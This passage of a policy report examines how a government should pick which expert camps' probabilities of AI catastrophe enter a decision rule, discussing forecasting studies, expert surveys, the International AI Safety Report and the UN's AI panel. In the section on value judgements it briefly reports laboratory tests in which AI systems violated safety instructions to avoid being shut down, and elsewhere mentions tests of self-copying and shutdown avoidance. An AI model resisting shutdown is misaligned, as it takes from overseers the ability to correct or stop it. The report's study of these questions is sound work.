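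Much of this dispute is about r, the chance that a pause becomes permanent. If losing superintelligence for ever is as bad as the catastrophe, the expected loss from a pause is 4 + 100r. When r is 21%, that loss is 25, the same as camp E's figure. With camp D in the set, a camp that otherwise agrees with B blocks the pause under maxmin if its r exceeds about 16%, but has no effect if its r is 1%. The two essays also disagree about values, since many people wouldn't count a future without superintelligence as a loss of 100, or as a loss at all. A set of priors can't represent that disagreement, so the government has to settle it separately.

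The most alarmed camp can also block a safeguard. Suppose a camp puts the probability of catastrophe at 95% and expects a modest safeguard, such as a testing rule, to make no difference. Its expected loss is 95 without the safeguard and 99 with it. If this camp is added to camps A to D, it becomes the worst case for both options, and the government rejects the safeguard under maxmin and, narrowly, under a plain average. If the camp instead agreed with the others about how well the safeguard works, its losses would be 95 without it and 23 with it, and the case for adoption would be overwhelming. The belief that a modest safeguard would make no difference isn't far-fetched, since the concerned forecasters expected no benefit from a testing requirement.

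Present harms raise a different problem. Suppose a camp agrees with A about the catastrophe, but counts an additional loss of 17 from harms that AI is already causing and that the safeguard won't affect. Its losses are 17.1 without the safeguard and 21.0 with it. Adding this camp to A through D leaves the worst loss without the safeguard at 20 but raises the worst loss with it to 21.0, so maxmin switches to rejection. Because these harms are the same either way, they can't be a reason to reject the safeguard, and they don't affect minimax regret, which compares the options within each prior. If the government uses maxmin, it should count only losses that its choice can change. It should then ask this camp about those losses, such as whether the safeguard would take money from existing protections or strengthen them.

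### The case against using the numbers at all

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and they see three ways a forecast might supply one. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but no past event resembles the extinction of humanity by AI. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, and no such theory of AI exists. The third is personal judgement, but nobody can check whether forecasters judge such rare events well. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

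The forecasting study gives several reasons to doubt the camps' probabilities. The highest initial forecast among the sceptics was 30 million times the lowest. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, and the participants called their own figures rough. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of several premises, and he admits that the number of premises may affect his answer because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability.

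But Carlsmith prefers numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because numbers communicate a view more clearly and help people to disagree productively. A decision doesn't always need a precise figure. Despite that enormous spread, all the sceptics were below 5% and would reject the safeguard. The concerned group's initial range, 4–65%, was much narrower in relative terms but crossed the 5% threshold. If a camp declines to give a probability, a government could therefore ask only whether it is above or below 5%.

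Refusing to answer that question too doesn't keep the camp neutral, because a government that goes without the safeguard acts as it would if the probability were below 5%, whatever reasons it gives. Narayanan and Kapoor propose looking for policies that are good at any probability, which works where such policies exist. If better hospital security costs 4 and prevents 5 in damage from ordinary cyberattacks, every camp can support it. Their approach doesn't help with a pause, which is worthwhile only if the danger is large.

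Translating "nobody knows" into a range from 0 to 100% would be a mistake, because under maxmin that range favours the safeguard, while Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against drastic restrictions. Their account of slow adoption and ordinary means of control also implies a low probability. The government should ask them to turn that account into a prior, and record their doubts about reliability as a reason for holding *every* camp's figure with low confidence.

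### How many independent opinions there are

Each group in the forecasting study would update most on the views of its own authorities. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for concerned participants was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own probabilities. If they did, the concerned median would fall from 25% to 6%, while the sceptical median wouldn't change. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would reach 5%, which would raise the sceptical median from 0.1% to 1%.

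Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would treat such a change more as a sign of important new evidence than as a lead to follow. Either way, 11 people who rely on the same few colleagues count as fewer than 11 independent sources, and as only about 1.8 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The concerned participants were also recruited through recommendations from one funder's staff and its wider community, and the sceptics had all taken part in the same tournament.

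The changes of mind in November 2026 also overlap. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their timelines in response to a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and names the AI Futures Project and Christiano as prominent examples. METR had found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Patel's essay cites the same finding and thanks Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with much of the research and writing. Patel's change of mind is therefore weak independent evidence for the AI Futures Project's view. The mathematical results behind Patel's change of mind are good evidence, but anyone can weigh them directly, and treating Patel's view as separate evidence would count them twice.

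Dependence among doubters' views is harder to trace from public statements. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) includes one critic who reports seeing no such improvement at work and another who argues that the main difficulty is defining a good measure of progress. Their different reasons are some evidence of independence. Familiarity with AI safety doesn't identify the better judges either. The 2025 expert survey found that those who knew least about the field were the least worried, but people may study it because they already worry.

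### What the resolved forecasts show

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI did so in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a 2025 follow-up, which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that had since occurred.

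This counts against slow forecasts of capabilities, but is weaker evidence about catastrophe. In 2023 the sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, higher than the concerned group's 10%. Neither group thought this would change the risk of catastrophe much. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was slightly lower if it happened. AI has since settled hundreds of important open problems, which by the forecasters' own account should barely have changed their estimates of the risk.

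There is reason to expect more movement than that, because several sceptics based their low figures on a lack of time before 2100. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2060, the period in which something could go wrong before 2100 grows from 40 years to 70. Those sceptics should raise their figures, and a government should ask both groups again before using numbers from 2023.

Better evidence about danger might come from tests of whether AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. A positive finding by 2030 would raise the sceptics' median risk estimate tenfold, to 1%. But Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. No answer to any of the study's 37 questions would raise the sceptics' median above 5%. Only one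 answer would lower the concerned participants' median below 5%, namely that the alignment problem had a solution in principle that most people who had studied it accepted.

Kokotajlo's forecast allows an earlier test, since it makes full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability is 55% and Erdil's is 5%. The evidence would favour Erdil by 95 to 45, or about two to one, if it doesn't happen, and Kokotajlo by 11 to one if it does. Either way, a likelihood-ratio test with a 5% cutoff would leave both priors in the set at the end of the year.

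## Who decides which views count

Evidence from 2027 is unlikely to rule out either Kokotajlo's prior or Erdil's, so someone has to decide whether to include both in the set, and under maxmin that person may in effect be choosing the policy.

When the set contains camps A to D, opponents of the safeguard can win by getting camp E added, which puts the cost at 25, or by getting camp D removed, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. If the safeguard would cost a company $10 million, the company would profit from any successful campaign that costs less. Supporters of the safeguard want to keep camp D in the set and camp E out.

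The decision rule also affects which arguments a lobby gains by funding. Suppose a lobby founds an institute that puts the probability of catastrophe at zero. If the government averages the camps' estimates, the institute lowers the average from 6.0% to 4.8%, and the government rejects the safeguard. Under maxmin the institute has no effect, because D still gives the worst figure for both options. A lobby that wants to stop a maxmin government from adopting the safeguard would do better to fund high estimates of the safeguard's cost.

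Excluding a camp is harder to detect than including one. Anyone can examine E's costing once E is in the set, but the published calculation contains no trace of D if D is never included.

### Dissent and manufactured doubt

Companies and foundations funded a campaign by conservative American think tanks against well-established climate science, according to the Social Science Research Council. As more think tanks joined, they formed what the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway called a "scientific Potemkin Village". A government that gave every institute one vote would have counted their campaign as widespread disagreement.

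But dissenters are sometimes right, so a government can't just exclude them. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, try to separate dissent that helps science from dissent that impedes it. On their account, dissent from a scientific hypothesis is harmful to knowledge when four conditions hold together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
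2. The dissenting research violates the field's established standards.
3. The research takes more care to avoid errors that hurt producers, such as needless regulation, than errors that endanger the public.
4. The two kinds of error fall largely on different people.

Such dissent impedes research because scientists spend time on objections they have already answered, and some avoid a topic or soften their conclusions for fear of attack. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* argues that such dissent can also encourage bad intellectual habits in the people who work amid it.

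Other philosophers dispute the test. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that dissent does harm mainly through skewed science and effective publicity for it. Outside agendas and severe consequences make that harm easier to do, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín go further and doubt that any such test is reliable enough to use, because bad faith is hard to prove, scientists disagree about the standards of their own fields, and honest dissenters can fail the same tests as dishonest ones. A campaign against bad dissent may also deter good dissent. They would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy and argue openly about the values behind a policy. Defenders of the test reply that exposing who paid for a piece of research is different from silencing the people who did it.

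The test is especially hard to apply to AI because it starts from a hypothesis that most of the field accepts, and no estimate of the risk from AI has that status. There are also no established standards for forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe. Each side can accuse the other of serving AI companies' interests, because the companies would save money if governments ignored the danger but may also gain prestige from claims that their products could end the world.

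A suspicious origin is therefore a better reason to check a camp's evidence than to exclude the camp. If an industry association paid for E's estimate of 25, the estimate might still be right, and the government can commission a second costing from someone with no stake in the result.

### What a lay decision maker can check

The officials who draw up the set usually can't judge the technical arguments themselves. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree:

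- the arguments that the experts give, including how well each one answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman warned against simply counting supporters. Suppose a leader believes a claim and a follower then endorses it. The endorsement is further evidence only if

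P(follower agrees | leader agrees, claim true) > P(follower agrees | leader agrees, claim false)

A disciple who would repeat whatever the leader believed is certain to agree whether the leader is right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence. A follower who agrees 90% of the time when the leader is right and 60% of the time when the leader is wrong adds a little. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely after hearing the leader should move to 60% after learning that this follower agrees.

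Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge whom to trust on a scientific question. Her first check is how close a person's expertise is to the question, from a layperson up to a leading researcher in that field. The second is signs of dishonesty, such as undisclosed conflicts of interest, selective quotation and misrepresentation of opponents. The third is signs of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or continuing to repeat a claim after others have refuted it. The last is whether the qualified researchers agree. For global warming, these checks clearly favored one side.

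The usual tests of expertise are less decisive for AI risk. Leading researchers hold opposite views, so there is no consensus and credentials don't separate the camps. Almost everyone who knows the field has an interest, whether in a company's shares, a safety organisation's grants or a reputation as a critic. Track records exist for predictions about capabilities but not for catastrophes. An official can still judge a camp's conduct by checking whether it discloses its funding, describes its opponents' arguments in terms they accept, and changes its figures when its predictions fail. Failing these checks is a reason to distrust a camp, whether or not its conclusion is popular.

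### The value judgement in a threshold

After examining a camp's evidence, the officials still have to decide whether it is strong enough. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that no such decision is purely scientific. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner would demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of an ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

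The same applies to admitting camp D to a set that contains A, B and C. Leaving D out when it is right adds 12 to the expected loss. Admitting it when the average of the other three is right adds 2.9, the net loss from an unnecessary safeguard. A government that wants to minimise expected loss should therefore admit D if its chance of being right is above 2.9 / (2.9 + 12), or 19.5%. Suppose the public thinks the catastrophe would be twice as bad, a loss of 200, and the safeguard still prevents four-fifths of it. The two errors then add 28 and 1.8 to the expected loss, and the cutoff falls to 6.1%, even though the evidence for D is the same.

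Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. Scientists don't know every use others will make of a result, so no single standard of evidence could suit all those uses.

In the smooth ambiguity model, experts can follow Jeffrey's suggestion by giving D a second-order weight of, say, 5% and leaving the government to choose how averse to ambiguity it wants to be. Maxmin doesn't use such weights, so somebody has to decide whether to include D. Nested sets restore part of the division of labour, since the experts only have to rank the camps.

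Rudner had anticipated the reply and objected that a scientist who states a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. In 2000, Heather Douglas made a more practical objection, using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. They had to decide how to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a probability. Calling those slides cancerous makes a false alarm more likely, and calling them harmless makes a missed danger more likely.

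Research on AI requires similar choices. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. One researcher may count this as an early case of losing control of AI, while another may attribute it to the artificial test conditions. Their estimates of the probability of losing control will differ partly for this reason. Asking experts for probabilities instead of verdicts reduces the influence of their values, but the government should also ask how they classified the doubtful cases.

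### How existing bodies choose

Researchers, forecasters and governments have all tried to collect expert views on AI, each with its own rule for deciding whose views count.

| Body | Who gets in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Recent authors at six leading AI venues who answer an invitation | 2,778 |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Volunteers whom the organisers screen for expertise, and superforecasters | 80 experts, 89 superforecasters |
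| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since 2025 | Invited specialists, superforecasters and members of the public | 339 experts at launch |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Writers under an appointed chair, and advisers whom governments and international bodies nominate | Over 100 experts, 32 nominating bodies |
| UN scientific panel, since 2026 | Applicants whom the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | 40 |

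### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, defines experts by their publication record. Its 2016 and 2022 surveys covered authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 edition added four more venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the NeurIPS and ICML authors' opinions were very similar to those of the full sample wherever the researchers checked. Adding venues within the field therefore made little difference. The rule still excludes economists, historians and security specialists, as well as company researchers who don't publish.

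The survey asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question. At 5%, the expected loss in the safeguard example is 5 whether or not the government adopts the safeguard, so the median respondent would be indifferent. At 16.2%, the expected loss is 16.2 without the safeguard and 7.2 with it, so the government should adopt it. The mean is much higher than the median because a large minority gave high figures. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A government given only the median or the mean could not tell that the respondents fell into more than one camp.

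Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part. If half of them put the risk above 5%, the share among all invited researchers would be 7.5% if nobody else agreed and 92.5% if everybody else did. The true share is unlikely to be near either limit. Most groups that the organisers compared responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance. But that comparison can't show whether worried people were more willing to answer than unworried people with the same background.

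An older poll shows how much response rates can vary between groups. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the write-up of a poll from about 2013, combined four groups with different outlooks. About 65% of the people invited from conferences on human-level AI replied, compared with 10% of the Greek association of AI researchers. The conference group therefore supplied 72 of the 170 answers, although it made up only a fifth of the people invited.

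Experts' forecasts can also differ by region. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74.

The other extreme is an audience that selects itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk* also reports a poll at a public event at Harvard University, where the mean answer was 50.5% before the talks began. The wording differed slightly from the 2023 survey's, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two, but people who spend an evening on the subject are probably already more worried than most. A government that took its priors from such an audience would strongly favour the safeguard under any of the rules in this report.

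### Forecasters and continuing panels

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts for its 2022 forecasting tournament by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. It screened hundreds of volunteers and chose 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

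The institute's 2023 study of disagreement, covered in the previous section, recruited people because they were concerned, and their median forecast was 25% at the start. Some of the gap between the two studies comes from their different definitions of catastrophe, but much of it must come from recruiting a worried group. Both ways of recruiting suited their purposes, since the tournament looked for the typical view of a field and the later study needed two opposing camps. A government that wants a set of priors is closer to the second case and can recruit the same way, as long as it doesn't mistake the concerned camp's figure for the opinion of AI experts in general.

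The tournament also recruited from a particular community. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety research, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters were less worried, and a critic could attribute the difference to community rather than expertise.

The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same kinds of people repeatedly over three years. It began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The launch report found no systematic differences between these professions, but individual experts disagreed a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.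 A set with one prior per profession would therefore miss most of the disagreement, so balancing professions can't replace finding out what people think.

Murphy and colleagues also report that most forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one in 2026, which Patel gave as a main reason for expecting faster progress. This early success is a reason not to exclude the camp that expects faster progress just because most of the panel disagreed with it, though it doesn't refute the 60% forecast.

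The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its launch report after an outside critic pointed out that it misdescribed the answers to a question about how the panel itself would later judge events, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel had reached its eighth round by June 2026, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Repeated rounds let a government see whether a camp revises its forecasts when they turn out wrong, which is one of the few checks on conduct that work for AI.

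### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have preferred written assessments to probabilities. After a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair an international report on AI safety. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first edition. Countries nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on the report's scope and wording. If advisers still disagree with a near-final draft, they can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

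Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 160 of the UN's 193 member states had no nominee. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

This arrangement protects the text from governments but gives one person great influence over who writes it. A footnote about a dissenting camp is also of little use to a reader who needs a probability. Under the rules, the writers must explain where experts disagree and why, but also stay neutral on policy. A government could use the report to find camps and trace their evidence, but it would still have to turn each account into a prior.

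### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the most elaborate selection rule. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), no more than two of its 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General selects members from an open call, weighing expertise, region, gender and countries' levels of development.

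More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The 19 women and 21 men on the panel come from 37 countries. Eight members are from African countries. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, have two members each.

The UN General Assembly appointed the artificial intelligence panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. It also records that Ukraine's delegate objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing links to a state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but asked its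 members to agree on rules for handling differences of opinion and to publish them. The Inquirer reported that an American official also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the members.

A dispute over who should control nominations lay behind the vote. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and some say in how the panel ran. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left open how the panel would make its own rules.

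At a briefing in June, the journalist Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two chairs, described the effect of consensus on the first report, calling its findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, machine transcript). Such a floor can leave out higher estimates. Camps A to D could all sign a statement that the probability of catastrophe is at least 0.1%, the lowest figure among them. A government that read only this statement and used 0.1% would reject the safeguard. If the panel also published the highest figure, 20%, a maxmin government would adopt the safeguard.

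Ressa said that any member could refuse to support a passage and that "dissent stays visible". But the report published in July describes itself as a broad consensus that no member need endorse in full, and doesn't identify who disagreed with what. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel's mandate was to document disagreements as well as consensus. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council approve reports by a two-thirds majority if it couldn't agree, with notes of dissenting opinions. The vote would stop a small group from blocking a finding, and the notes would keep that group's view available to readers building a set of priors.

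The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so a camp that expects a catastrophe to start with military AI has no place in the panel's reports, whoever its members are.

### Complaints from several sides

Some critics think AI companies have too much influence. By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The limit of two members per affiliation restrains a single company but not the industry, since five companies could hold ten seats. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, one of the experts' top concerns was that AI companies could gain power over the governments that should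 oversee them.

One argument for including company staff on a panel is that they know things outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave. Without them, the panel would depend on what companies choose to publish. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN report already relies heavily on evidence from developers, while warning that developers assess their own systems. A panel could question company researchers as witnesses without making them members, and publish their answers.

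Other critics think the AI safety community is overrepresented. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear why the UN report gives so much space to catastrophic risk and so little to the harms of existing systems, and note that its emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Bengio, who co-leads the AI safety organisation LawZero, co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel had relied on that report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would be.

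The best answer to this complaint is the large survey of published AI researchers, most of whom don't work on safety. Many of them also saw at least a 10% chance of a disastrous outcome, so the concern isn't limited to one community. This justifies including a concerned camp in the set, but not drawing most of the priors from it.

Another complaint is that social scientists and people from poorer countries are underrepresented. Members of the UN panel are mostly AI specialists, and the AI Impacts survey's publication rule excludes almost everyone else. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's supposedly neutral definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. Scholars who study companies and institutions might have noticed this omission sooner. By contrast, Tech Policy Press, in *UN Launches AI Panel and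 Dialogue But Questions Linger*, warned that the panel's limit on members of each nationality may exclude world-class talent.

Including more nationalities may not bring in new camps. Ressa said the panel found it easy to reach consensus across national lines. But people from more countries can contribute evidence that others lack. The UN report describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Researchers who work only on English-language systems could easily miss such a harm.

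Fringe views are also a concern. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction will object to including a camp that puts its probability at 99%, and someone who expects extinction will object to a camp that puts it at zero. Consensus reports tend to drop both camps, while maxmin can let a single extreme camp determine the choice. The number of people who hold a view is weak evidence of whether it is true, especially in a young field. A small camp with a detailed account and testable predictions has a stronger case for inclusion than a large camp with neither.

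### Procedures for admitting camps

Published criteria are the usual remedy, and they help most if the government fixes them before it knows who will apply. The UN published its criteria, but outsiders can't reconstruct how it used them to choose 40 people from 2,600 applicants. The criteria also call for balance by region and gender but don't mention views on AI risk, so a panel could meet all of them and still contain a single camp. A government building a set of priors could require at least one candidate for each serious account of the danger. Criteria that reward evidence others can check are harder for a lobby to exploit than criteria that reward status, which it can gain by founding an institute and hiring people with doctorates.

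Another option is for each camp to name the people on the other side whose arguments it finds hardest to answer. This guards against weak spokespeople but lets opponents pick the mildest ones. In the 2023 study, the concerned participants' first forecasts ranged from 4% to 65%. If the sceptics had chosen the participant at 4% to represent that group, the worst losses would have been 4 without the safeguard and 4.8 with it, and a maxmin government would have rejected the safeguard. Opponents' nominees should therefore only supplement a camp's own choices.

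A government would find it harder to exclude a camp quietly if it had to give a written reason. Explaining decisions to 2,560 individual applicants would be a burden, but a government considering ten camps could write a page for each one it rejects. The page should name the criterion the camp failed and the evidence that would change the decision. Readers can then check whether the government applies its reasons consistently. If it rejects D because nobody can verify a 20% forecast of an unprecedented event, it should reject A's 0.1% forecast for the same reason.

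Conflicts of interest need similar treatment. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and published no declarations by individual members. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want individual declarations made public, and rules on when members must stand aside. Disclosure alone doesn't settle what to do about a conflict, because readers who know about it can allow for it but still have to judge the argument. This applies to their own article too, since Dignum sat on the body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

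The government should also publish its results with and without each camp. Five camps can form 31 different sets, and under maxmin the government adopts the safeguard only with the eight that include D and leave out E. Publishing the results would show that there is no point arguing about A, B and C, because only D and E affect the decision. It would also show lobbyists which camps to attack or defend, but that is tolerable if they have to attack the evidence and if the list of camps is final before the results appear.

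The people who choose the members should not also choose the policy. A minister who controls the list can get either decision while applying maxmin correctly. The UN has only partly separated the two roles. Its officials can't review or approve the panel's findings, but the states that appoint the members also make policy, and the panel's secretariat is in a UN office with its own policy mandate. Tucker and colleagues recommend a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work, and pooled funding so that no single government's money pays for a particular report.

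Selecting views can't be fully separated from deciding policy, because any entry threshold contains a judgement about whether a missed catastrophe or an unnecessary safeguard is worse. A selection committee has no authority to make that judgement for the public, but an elected government could make it in advance by publishing how bad it considers each error. The committee would then apply that standard to the evidence, and would not see the policy calculation until it has closed the list.

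As a result, the committee couldn't concentrate its search on the camps that matter most. A second round would reduce this problem. After publishing the first results, the government could invite new evidence about D and E, and about any camp the committee had missed, and have the same committee judge it by the same criteria.
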